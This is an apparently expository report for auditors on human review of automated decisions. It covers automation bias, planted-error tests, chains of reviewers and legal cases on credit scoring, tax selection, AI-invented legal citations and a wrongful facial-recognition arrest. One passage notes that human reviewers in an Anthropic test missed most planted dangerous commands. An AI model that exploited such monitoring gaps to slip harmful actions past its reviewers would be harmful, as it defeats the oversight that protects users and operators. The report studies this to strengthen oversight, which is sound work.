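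The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews about such decisions saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Those who volunteered for an interview may differ from the rest, but their answers suggest that a reviewer might notice discrimination and still let it through.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a later American experiment in which 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI that preferred candidates of particular races. The participants' choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Senior author Aylin Caliskan said the researchers used a laboratory experiment partly because real hiring data is almost impossible to get.

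The mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* can also be read as a planted-error test. Even very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong AI suggestions. Anthropic's reviewers missed most of the planted dangerous commands. These tasks are very different from deciding benefit claims, so an auditor shouldn't use either result as an estimate for a benefits office. But detection was so poor in both that an office claiming to catch most errors should have to support the claim with its own test.

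Field evidence from public services is more encouraging, since hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected for some of the faulty scores. They could look up the original records, whereas participants in experiments usually see only what the researchers show them. This access may explain some of the difference in results, but nobody planted the Allegheny errors, and the county's data can't be used to calculate a reliable detection rate.

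A human reviewer can also make a good system worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* summarises research in which people struggled to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems became more advanced. People and AI together rarely did better than the AI alone. This is a reason to measure false overrides as carefully as missed errors. It doesn't generally justify removing the reviewer, because accuracy in an experiment doesn't measure a claimant's chance to explain an unusual situation to somebody who can act on it.

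### Tests of remedies

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer is among the better-supported remedies. *Beyond AI advice* compares showing people AI advice with collecting human and AI judgements independently and then combining them. Independent judgements can produce more accurate decisions because the AI's answer can't influence the human's, but the advantage depends on the task. In the deception experiment, where unaided people were close to guessing, accepting more of the AI's advice would have worked at least as well.

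The benefits office could have each caseworker record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, and send any claim where the two differ to a second person. If they differed on 12% of claims, the second person would have 1,200 files to read, which would take 400 hours. The office would also need the 3,300 hours for the first reading, so this remedy can't help an office that lacks the staff to read its claims.

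Explanations have a weaker record. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, both AI systems showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including gender and nationality in the generic version. The professionals could see the discrimination, and it still influenced them. The experiment shows that explanations don't reliably prevent this influence, but not whether they reduce it, because everyone who received recommendations also received explanations. Sterz and colleagues note that studies of confidence scores, which show the reviewer the system's level of certainty, have had inconsistent results.

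They say the same about training. One reason may be that "training" can mean anything from a warning about automation bias to months of practice. HCAMag reports that in the American hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations. That is useful for a short exercise, but most of the bias remained.

Practice with feedback looks more promising than a warning. In one of the letter-search experiments, students who learned the result of each planted trial found 75.1% of the targets, compared with 68.0% for those without feedback. Reviewers of AI recommendations seldom find out whether they were right, and the professionals in the European study complained about this. The EU Policy Lab's 2025 summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, recommends giving decision-makers data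 on their own performance and possible biases. Auditors can collect that data with planted errors because they know the right answers.

Lighter caseloads should help when fatigue or haste causes the misses. In a study of airport screeners reported by CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, detection of planted threats began to drop after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. Screeners make a visual judgement every few seconds, so a caseworker who reads three files an hour may tire differently.

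Extra time alone may not stop people from missing rare errors. Becker and colleagues list several attempts that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search the same image reduced the effect in one study but not in another. The benefits office shouldn't assume that a longer minimum review time or a supervisor's second look will double its detection rate.

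How caseworkers use their review time also matters. In their exam-grading workshops, Faas and colleagues found that participants had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. That would be a reasonable way to supervise a tool, but an office that has to consider every claim can use it only to decide where caseworkers look most closely. It also makes errors outside the known weak spots easier to miss.

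Requiring caseworkers to give reasons for agreement might help, because someone who has to name a fact from the file must first find one. But caseworkers could learn to paste the same sentence into every claim. The benefits office could test the requirement by applying it to a random half of its planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, it would need just under 100 planted errors in each half. Reviewing them would take about 65 hours, and detecting a smaller improvement would require a much larger test.

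### Knowing about the test, low stakes and disputed answers

Staff usually know that their employer tests them, even if they don't know when. The airport screeners knew, and this may have made them more careful. Keeping the tests secret could damage trust and probably wouldn't work for long, since caseworkers talk to each other. It is better to tell staff that test claims exist, but not which ones they are, and to mix them into the queue throughout the year. If the March backlog includes some, the auditor can at least compare a bad month with a normal one.

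Caseworkers may also recognise the test claims. In a study cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners judged about a third of planted threat images to be unrealistic. Caseworkers might notice an address in a test file that doesn't exist, or letters that all have the same style. If they open far more documents in control claims than in ordinary claims with similar scores, they have probably guessed that somebody is watching.

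Mistakes in experiments have few consequences for participants. The human resources professionals in the European study earned an average of €6.00 for their choices, and no one lost a job because of those choices. Real caseworkers have more reason to be careful, but they also have targets, tired colleagues and a supervisor who may dislike overrides. Because these pressures work in opposite directions, the detection rate in a laboratory could be higher or lower than the rate in an office. Experiments are better for comparing two ways of presenting advice than for predicting how many errors a particular team will catch.

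Planted errors work only when the auditor knows the right answer, which excludes many questions of judgement and the disputes about fairness that Langer and colleagues describe. If the auditor plants only clear mistakes, the detection rate applies only to clear mistakes. The caseworkers might catch every missing letter and still be too harsh in judging whether someone is fit for work.

For claims that depend on judgement, the auditor can test consistency. The auditor can write two fictional claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality, then give them to different caseworkers, or to the same caseworker a long time apart. If caseworkers refuse one version more often across enough pairs, nationality is affecting their decisions, even if reasonable people disagree about whether either claim should succeed. The auditor can also vary the tool's recommendation on otherwise identical files.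 The difference in caseworkers' decisions measures how much the tool influences them.

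## What case records show when a decision is divided among people and tools

A planted error can show that a mistake got past both the caseworker and the supervisor, but often not why. Auditors can learn more about the reasons from complaint decisions, court orders and police files, which record what each participant did and believed. These records cover only cases that went wrong and that somebody pursued, so they can't show how often review fails. They do help auditors find out where the decision was actually made, which is often not where the organisation said.

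### How review disappears between people

A benefits caseworker with a backlog may let a doubtful refusal through because the supervisor still has to sign it. The supervisor sees the caseworker's name and assumes somebody has read the file. The supplier assumes they both check the original documents, as required in its manual. Each assumption is reasonable given what each party can see, yet nobody reads the claim. Adding another signature may make this worse by giving everyone earlier in the chain another reason to check less carefully.

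An early score can also keep some claims from reaching reviewers at all. Suppose the office has its caseworkers read only the 2,000 claims the tool rates riskiest, and these contain 150 of the year's 500 wrong recommendations. Even if the caseworkers catch every error in those claims, the other 350 will remain, and an auditor who samples only the claims they read will find no missed errors.

When a generated summary leaves out a document, everyone who relies on the summary misses the same fact. Unrecorded tools can also mislead reviewers. Suppose a caseworker pastes a long medical report into a public chatbot and copies the answer into the case note. The supervisor reads a specific, well-written reason and concludes that the caseworker studied the report. An auditor might conclude the same, since the procedure requires a specific reason. The chatbot would not appear in the office's diagram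 of its decision chain or in its contract with the supplier.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two simple solutions. Blaming the most senior person ignores how little that person may have known or controlled, and blaming the whole organisation holds no individual responsible. He argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and excusing ignorance only when they could not have been expected to know better. A supervisor who doesn't know that summaries omit letters has a fair excuse the first time, but a much weaker one after a dozen successful appeals about missing letters.

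In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite outcome, in which one person gets too much of the blame. She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

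Both problems can affect the same decision. Before anyone complains about a refusal, the caseworker, the supervisor and the supplier can each believe that checking it was someone else's job. After a complaint, an investigator opens the log and finds the caseworker's name beside the decision, but not the names of the manager who set the caseload or the engineer who designed the summary.

### Why three checks may be worth only one

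Suppose three people check every claim, each misses 30% of the tool's errors, and a correction by any of them stands. If their misses are independent, so that one person missing an error doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, the chance that an error gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and about 14 of the office's 500 errors remain. If the second and third people follow the first, all the errors the first person missed remain, which is 30%, or 150 errors.

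Most offices will fall somewhere in between. If the later two follow the first in a share *k* of claims and check independently in the rest, the share of errors that all three miss is

0.30 × *k* + 0.027 × (1 − *k*)

People can also miss the same errors without copying each other. Suppose all three rely on the generated summary, and it leaves out the decisive document in 100 of the 500 claims. Each person misses those 100 errors and 50 of the other 400, so each still misses 30%. Even if they never see each other's work, about 101 errors get past all three.

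| How the three checks are related | Errors left, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | about 14 |
| The later two follow the first in one claim in ten | about 27 |
| The later two follow the first in half the claims | about 82 |
| Nobody follows anyone, but all rely on a summary that hides 100 errors | about 101 |
| The later two always follow the first | 150 |

If reviewers simply follow earlier results in only one claim in ten, the number of remaining errors doubles. In *Bock v. Pressler*, three teams and two sets of software checks preceded the lawyer's four-second scan, but they mostly covered the same basic data.

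An organisation therefore can't work out how well its review performs by multiplying each person's miss rate. The supervisor's contribution depends on how many errors they catch among those the caseworker has already approved, and a supervisor who catches 70% of errors in a separate test may catch almost none of these. Having three people read every claim properly would take the office 10,000 hours a year. If the second and third people always followed the first, the office would spend about 6,700 of those hours without catching any more errors.

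### Double checking in practice

Hospitals have the most experience with double checking, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. It rated only three studies as good quality, and just one of those linked double checking to fewer errors.

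*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), a later study of a children's hospital, suggests a reason. Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses. Where hospital policy required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. More than 90% were "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose the first had calculated. The researchers found no significant link between the required checks and fewer errors. But nurses hardly ever skipped a required check, so there were few doses where one was missed to compare against. The study also provides almost no evidence of how well independent checks would work.

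Errors were less common when nurses did a second check that the policy didn't require. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a dose needs checking. Careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a second check, so the check itself might not be the cause.

A second person doesn't reliably protect against automation bias either. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights. The crews were about as likely as the people working alone to miss events the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members had the same automated aid, much as the caseworker and the supervisor have the same score and summary.

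A second reviewer could still be useful. A benefits supervisor who opened the original documents before seeing the caseworker's decision would be doing something the nurses almost never did. If the supervisor first sees the score, the summary and the caseworker's approval, the check is primed, and the hospital evidence gives little reason to expect it to catch many more errors.

### A credit score from another company

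The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a decision divided between two companies. A lender refused credit to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA gave her some of the data she asked for but refused to explain how it had calculated her score, citing trade secrets. It argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision.

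The Court disagreed, according to Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. The Court relied on the German court's account that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in nearly all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection. If only the lender had made an automated decision, only the lender would have had to explain the logic behind it, and the lender probably didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

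Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, call the premise of the judgment questionable. In their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors and not to decide on the score alone. An auditor needs to check whether lenders followed that instruction. If a supplier's contract with a benefits office describes its score as "advisory" but the office refuses 99% of the claims that score badly, the refusals are better evidence than the contract of who decides.

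The Austrian data protection authority applied the judgment to the credit agency KSV1870 in September 2025. Its decision, *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)*, describes how an energy supplier rejected a customer in October 2023. The man had hired a service company to find him electricity and gas contracts. The company filled in the supplier's online form, and within a minute the supplier sent one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. In the refusal, the supplier told him to take any questions to KSV1870.

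The supplier's system had requested a score from KSV1870's database. By the man's account the score was 403, and a later letter from the supplier suggested that the company automatically refused anyone with 400 or more. Each company argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it. KSV1870 said that it only supplied information and had no say in whom the supplier accepted. The supplier said that the refusal hadn't significantly affected the man, because he had found another contract. It added that, even if Article 22 did apply, it couldn't have people check every application, because it received up to 10,000 a month. The supplier had referred the man to KSV1870 for answers, while KSV1870 said in its privacy notice that the assessment was up to its business partner alone.

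The supplier's own statement and the timing of the emails showed that no human had taken part. The authority reasoned that nobody could check the application, query a database, decide and write a message in one minute. The timestamps were such clear evidence because the whole process was so short. If the supplier had delayed the second email until the next morning, the same automated refusal would have looked like a decision that a person might have considered overnight.

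The authority found that both companies had made automated decisions, but it cleared the supplier under Article 22 because automation was necessary for entering into contracts on that scale. It calculated that checking even 6,000 applications a month at 30 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time staff. KSV1870 had no contract with the man and no other exception to rely on, so the authority barred it from calculating scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consents. The ban covers only him, as datenschutz notizen also notes. Both companies had broken the law by not telling him about the automated decision.

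After the customer objected, KSV1870 rechecked his score by hand and improved it. The supplier offered him a contract on different terms about twelve weeks after the refusal, too late to help him because he had already signed a more expensive one elsewhere. The authority accepted the recheck and offer as the human intervention that the law requires after an automated decision.

In a separate case, a June 2026 ruling required evidence of a particular decision. A man had asked an Austrian credit agency to explain its scoring. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. A lower court ruled for him because such scores were a decisive factor in how the agency's clients treated their customers. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a concrete decision about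 this man, rather than merely that someone might have, or how it had affected him.

When a customer asked to pay by invoice or in instalments, the mail-order company could get a credit rating from an agency in its own corporate group or from the outside agency. It could also refuse automatically because of its own internal score. Seven years later, a record that somebody looked up a score does not show which of these, if any, decided the outcome. An auditor will have the same problem if the benefits office's log shows only that caseworkers retrieved a score for every claim. The office needs to keep the score, the outcome and the link between them.

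### Software that chooses which tax returns people examine

The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, runs tax returns through automated selection rules. If a return triggers no rule, the computer issues the tax assessment. If it triggers one, an official may check it manually. The finance ministry asked the Dutch data protection authority whether this needed a new law, and the authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (October 2024).

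It advised that selecting a return is itself a decision under Article 22, even though an official examines the return afterwards. The selection is usually lawful without a special law, because an ordinary check doesn't significantly affect the taxpayer and an official considers the case before anything more serious happens. But the official's involvement is meaningful only if they know how the selection rule works. For example, a rule might select first-time home buyers because they often make mistakes, and the official then has to find out whether this buyer made one. An official who doesn't know why the return was selected can't test the assumption behind the rule, and may treat the selection itself as a sign that something is wrong.

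In the authority's example, a decision about who gets a home visit is still fully automated if in practice the computer alone makes it and the official doesn't know exactly how the rule works. Selection can also have cumulative effects. One extra check is a small burden, but if being selected this year makes someone more likely to be selected next year, they may face corrections and investigations that other people with the same tax affairs avoid.

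Leaving a return unexamined does little harm in this system, because the computer generally accepts what the taxpayer declared. This would not be true in a benefits office whose tool refused claims by default, where the people who most needed a reviewer could be those whose claims the software never selected for review.

When the authority gave this advice, it had not investigated what officials did. In March 2025 it asked the tax administration about its selection tools, and in August it described the answers in a letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), and its annexes, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). The administration was using more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%. It didn't know whether there was any for a few others.

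The authority did not accept the three-quarters as proof of review and told the administration to assess whether the intervention was also meaningful. Other answers gave the authority reason to doubt that it was. For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no documented source. For more than a quarter, the administration couldn't say or didn't state how many rules the tool contained. Individual officials may have known more than their departments wrote down. But an organisation that can't say what rules a tool applies will struggle to prove that the officials who receive the results understand them.

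The administration delivered a plan on time in December 2025. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the authority called the plan a solid basis and noted that the administration aimed to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026. Progress seems to have been slow. According to a headline from the newspaper Trouw on 11 November 2026, listed in Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026), the administration had examined 3 of 100 algorithms.

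The same day, the authority reported that the tax administration had failed on 10 of the 12 data protection subjects it checked. The administration could not show that meaningful human intervention took place, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). It also lacked adequate systems for logging who looks at which data, which probably makes it harder to show that officials examined a return. A spokesperson said the administration was not satisfied with the findings and was looking at what it could improve sooner, but that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years. The state secretary responsible for taxation told parliament that the report was sharp and gave a clear picture, according to 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026).

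A lack of proof that human review is meaningful does not show that no review takes place. Early results from separate government research gave no indication that Dutch public services make fully automated decisions based on profiling, according to a letter to parliament published by 1848.nl. Both findings can be true, because researchers may see officials handling cases without being able to tell how much the officials considered.

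At a related Dutch agency, Dienst Toeslagen, one team's work can end up in another team's decisions. The agency, which pays benefits, has used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and to offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found by the algorithm. The national audit office warned in 2025 that colleagues who look for misuse could also see the advisers' notes. An investigator who read one of those notes might not know that software had led to the conversation. The agency still uses the algorithm and has not entered it in a public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). An auditor who started from the register would therefore not know to ask about it.

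### Invented citations that passed between two law firms

Two law firms represented the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a civil case against an insurer in a federal court in California. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who incorporated it into the brief. The lawyer didn't tell them that AI had produced some of the research. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

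About nine of the 27 citations in the brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, discovered this when he tried to look up the citations. He wrote in his order that the brief had initially persuaded or at least intrigued him. When he asked K&L Gates about the two cases he couldn't find, the firm removed them and filed a revised brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The lawyers explained where the material had come from only after Wilner ordered them to give sworn statements.

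The sender could expect the firm finishing the brief to check the outline, and the recipients could expect a fellow lawyer's outline to be based on real research. An outline also looks much the same whether or not its author has read the cases. At five minutes each, checking all 27 citations would have taken only a little over two hours.

The revised brief is more troubling for an auditor. The firm had clear warning from Wilner's question, but its lawyers corrected only the two errors he had pointed out and did not recheck the rest. A benefits office could do the same after a successful appeal, paying that claimant without looking for other files in which the summary left out a letter.

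Wilner thought it wrong to send AI-generated research to other lawyers without saying so, because this put them at risk, and he found K&L Gates's failure to check it deeply troubling. The lawyer who had used the tools admitted what had happened and expressed remorse. Wilner rejected the briefs, refused the plaintiff's request for evidence, and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. He did not penalise any lawyer individually. This fits his view that the lawyers had failed collectively, although Thompson might have objected that it let each of them off lightly.

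The false citations were easy to expose because anyone can look up a court case, but a benefits claimant usually can't see the summary a caseworker relied on and may never learn that a letter was missing from it. The sworn statements were also needed to establish which firm had introduced the citations and that an AI tool was involved, because checking the brief could only reveal that the citations were false.

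### A face match that led to an arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. He hadn't stolen them. Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) describes how the police came to suspect him.

The shop's security contractor had reviewed the surveillance video and sent the police a copy. An examiner at the state police ran a still image from the video through facial recognition software, which compared it with millions of photos. Williams's driving licence photo was among the results, and the examiner sent it to the Detroit police as a lead. The examiner's report stated in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification or sufficient grounds for an arrest. Detroit investigators then put the photo in a six-photo line-up and showed it to the security contractor,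 who picked out Williams.

The police nominally had two pieces of evidence, a software match and a witness, but the line-up mostly repeated the software's comparison. The witness, a contractor, had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the video used in the software search. The software had searched millions of faces for one that resembled the man in that video, so it is not surprising that the contractor, who had watched it, chose the face the software found.

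Everyone involved could point to another safeguard. The examiner had sent only a lead, with a warning on it, and could expect detectives to investigate further. The detectives had a witness. The contractor had been asked only which picture looked most like the man in the video, and could assume that the police had other reasons for suspecting the people in the line-up. Williams had an alibi, but nobody had checked for one.

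The police held Williams for about 30 hours. During questioning, he put the surveillance image next to his face to show he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case and later apologised. Detroit's police chief at the time blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. His explanation is partly fair, since the detectives had ignored a written warning. But it also puts the blame on the people closest to the arrest, as Elish would predict, and barely addresses the process that let them treat a line-up as confirmation of a match.

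An auditor could find the mistake in the police file because it contained both the lead report and the record of who had viewed the line-up. Counting signatures and identifications would have turned up nothing wrong. The auditor would find the problem only by tracing each piece of evidence to its source and seeing that both relied on the same blurred image.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put a person found by the software in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The new rules therefore require evidence from outside the software, which the original investigation lacked, rather than just another person to approve the match. The city also agreed to audit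 cases since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

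## How to trace a decision across people and tools

To find a mistake like the one in the Detroit case, an auditor can trace a few sampled decisions from end to end instead of testing one sign-off. The auditor maps the decision chain, looks for tools missing from the map, rebuilds individual cases, asks who could have changed the outcome, and alters one element to see whether the decision changes.

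Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) developed the broader idea behind this, reviewability, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. An organisation should keep records that let others assess both a single decision and the process that produced it. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which judges mostly ask whether a public body decided properly, such as by considering all the relevant information, not whether it reached the right answer. If the benefits office refuses a claim without considering the claimant's medical evidence, the process is at fault even if the claimant turns out not to qualify.

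One framework divides the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, so a trace can lead back to a choice someone made when the office bought the software, years before the claim arrived.

### Mapping the chain

The auditor lists every point where a person or tool can drop, rank, summarise or change a case, and names the person or tool. For each point, the auditor notes what arrives, what goes on to the next step and what is left out, which is almost everything when a forty-page file becomes a 200-word summary.

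Counting cases helps to find decision points missing from the trace. If 10,400 claims arrive in a year and the scoring tool processes 10,000, something removed the other 400 before they reached the tool. Perhaps a clerk closed them as incomplete, or the online form rejected them.

An auditor should also map tools that only sort the post. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software that reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The software labels letters by theme so that staff can send them to the right benefit team, and flags people who may need urgent help. DWP says this does not influence decisions about who is entitled to benefits, but a letter with the wrong label might still arrive late or reach the wrong team.

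The map should also continue past the first decision. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes how something an AI tool leaves out of police evidence could affect the charge, then a defence lawyer's advice, and then the trial.

The map should also include people who oversee the system from further away. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and change the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. They provide a template for recording who does what in each layer. When they filled it in for a hiring process, they found a risk that two officially appointed overseers would each leave the job to the other.

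### Finding tools that nobody recorded

The first map will show only the tools that managers know about. *Your policy is why they went around you* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has cited research in which 71% of employees had used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. The figure doesn't show how many used these tools in decisions about people.

Asking senior staff which tools were used is not enough to trace a decision. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa football club not to give any tickets to fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli team. West Midlands Police had recommended this, and afterwards gave the group a written report so that it could reconsider. The report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. According to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to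 safety advisory groups*, the chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee said the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable also told MPs "We do not use AI", then wrote to correct this.

Some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Senior officers repeated these claims to the advisory group and to MPs. The invented match exposed the use of Copilot because anyone could check it against a fixture list. If Copilot had omitted a true fact instead, the report would have contained no such clue.

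At the benefits office, the auditor should first get managers to agree not to punish anyone for naming a tool, then interview the people who write the case notes. "Show me how you dealt with your last long medical report" is a better question than "Do you use AI?" Purchase records can reveal AI subscriptions and AI features bundled with software the office already had. Network records show visits to chatbot sites from office computers, but not from a caseworker's own phone. Documents may also contain traces of AI use, such as a reference to a benefit rule that doesn't exist or the same unusual sentence in notes by different people. These checks can still miss a tool, so the map should state where the auditor looked.

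### Rebuilding a case

The auditor then selects some decided claims and rebuilds each one from the first input to the final letter. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a 2026 essay by Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes making this a regular exercise. In a proof drill, a team from several departments has a fixed time to rebuild one recent case from its records. The resulting file should contain:

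- a timestamped trail of the input, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken;
- the version of the system in force, with its instructions, main settings and approval for any major changes;
- the main inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from;
- the person responsible for the review, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes.

Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for producing the file in some kinds of work and adjusting it to the risk. An organisation that misses the limit should fix the gap and repeat the drill, but it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

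The essay reports no results from organisations that have tried this. A drill also tests the records more than the review, because an office could reconstruct a fully documented decision in an hour even if the reviewer had approved it without examining it. The auditor, not the office, should choose the cases and include some that left the chain early.

It is often hardest to reconstruct what each person could see. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, one contributor points out that some facts exist only at the moment of decision, such as what the reviewer saw and whether they could still intervene. They are lost if the software doesn't record them then. The written procedure can't replace these records, because daily practice tends to differ from it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to record "what actually occurs".

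### Asking who could have changed the outcome

At each point on the map, the auditor asks whether anyone could have changed the outcome and whether anyone did. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains that an ordinary log doesn't show whether anyone could have intervened, because it records only that an action took place, when, and whether the system permitted it. The log must also record who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how long they had before the action took effect. For example, if the benefits supervisor received a refusal at 16:58 and the system posted it at 17:00, the supervisor had two minutes to intervene.

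Janssen argues this from logic and has designed an experiment to test it on expert panels, but has not yet reported results. The logic seems sound for the supervisor's two minutes, even without an experiment.

For each person, the auditor should record authority, time and information separately, because someone may have had the power to stop a refusal and an hour to do it, but no reason to think anything was wrong. The same applies to people in the systemic and compliance layers. A quality officer who could have changed the summary tool's settings in May had no direct part in a refusal in June, but could have prevented it.

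### Changing one thing

A rebuilt case shows what happened, but not which part of it affected the final decision. To find out, the auditor changes one input or output in a copy of the case, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the decision changes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had AI models judge whether company filings were good, neutral or bad news for investors, once from the full text and once from an AI-generated summary. One basic summarising method changed the judgement in 31.5% of cases. The models changed their judgement in 7.0% of cases when they reread the full text, so not every change was due to the summary.

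The researchers then took summaries that had changed the judgement and put back caveats and comparisons that the summaries had left out. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they put back the same number of other facts. AI models made these judgements, so the percentages don't apply to caseworkers. An auditor can still use the method by measuring how often decisions differ when nothing has changed and comparing the effect of a missing document with that of an irrelevant one.

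### One refused claim

Suppose the auditor traces a disability claim that the benefits office refused in June. The office's diagram shows the scoring tool, the language model, the caseworker and the supervisor. The auditor finds another tool in the purchase records, because the scanning contract includes software that labels incoming post. The claimant had posted a doctor's letter about her mobility a week after sending her form.

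| Step | Check it passed | Evidence from the trace | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailroom clerk scans the letter | Pages legible and filed under the right claim | Original scan and scan log | The letter was in the file, but the clerk's job did not include reading it |
| Sorting software labels it | 96% of test pages labelled correctly, against a target of 95% | Saved label and software version | It labelled the letter "general correspondence" instead of "medical evidence" |
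| Scoring tool recommends refusal | Correct on 95% of claims | Saved inputs and score | Its input said "medical evidence: none" |
| Language model writes the summary | No invented facts | Saved prompt and summary | The prompt included only forms and documents labelled as evidence |
| Caseworker refuses the claim | Opened every document the summary cited and gave a specific reason | List of documents displayed; case note | The letter never appeared on the caseworker's screen |
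| Supervisor signs | Reason matched the summary; signed before posting | Saved copy of the supervisor's screen | The supervisor saw only the score, summary and case note |
| Quality officer samples summaries each month | Found no invented facts | Test sheets | The officer did not look for omissions |
| Compliance officer checks refusals | A human had approved every one | Monthly report | The officer counted approvals |

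Every step passed its own check, but nobody read the letter. The scoring tool and the language model both relied on the same wrong label, so the caseworker saw two results that seemed to confirm each other but shared the same error. The purchase file shows that the supplier had kept the summaries short by limiting them to forms and evidence. The office accepted this setting without asking how reliable the labels were.

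The caseworker and the supervisor could both have changed the outcome, but neither had any sign that the letter existed. The quality officer could have had the setting changed, but was checking for a different fault.

The auditor now corrects the label on a copy of the claim and runs the tools again. The recommendation changes to "pay", and the summary mentions the letter in all ten runs, compared with none of the ten under the old label. To test whether the summary affects people's decisions, the auditor asks six caseworkers from another office to decide the claim, and shows them all the original recommendation to refuse. The three who see the old summary refuse the claim, and the three who see the new one pay it. If three of the six would have paid whichever summary they saw, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that all three got the new one.

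The auditor can now search for other refusals where the summary left out a page labelled "general correspondence". If the office has 140 such refusals, reading them all would take about 47 hours.

The quality officer's mistake is understandable, because a checker can look up each statement in a summary but has nothing to look up when a fact is left out. In one review cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), clinicians found 46 omissions but only five inventions in 147 AI summaries of patient records. AI checkers also struggle to notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that neither rewording their instructions nor having several of them vote made them good at noticing what was missing from clinical notes. Listing the facts in the source and checking each one against the note worked better.

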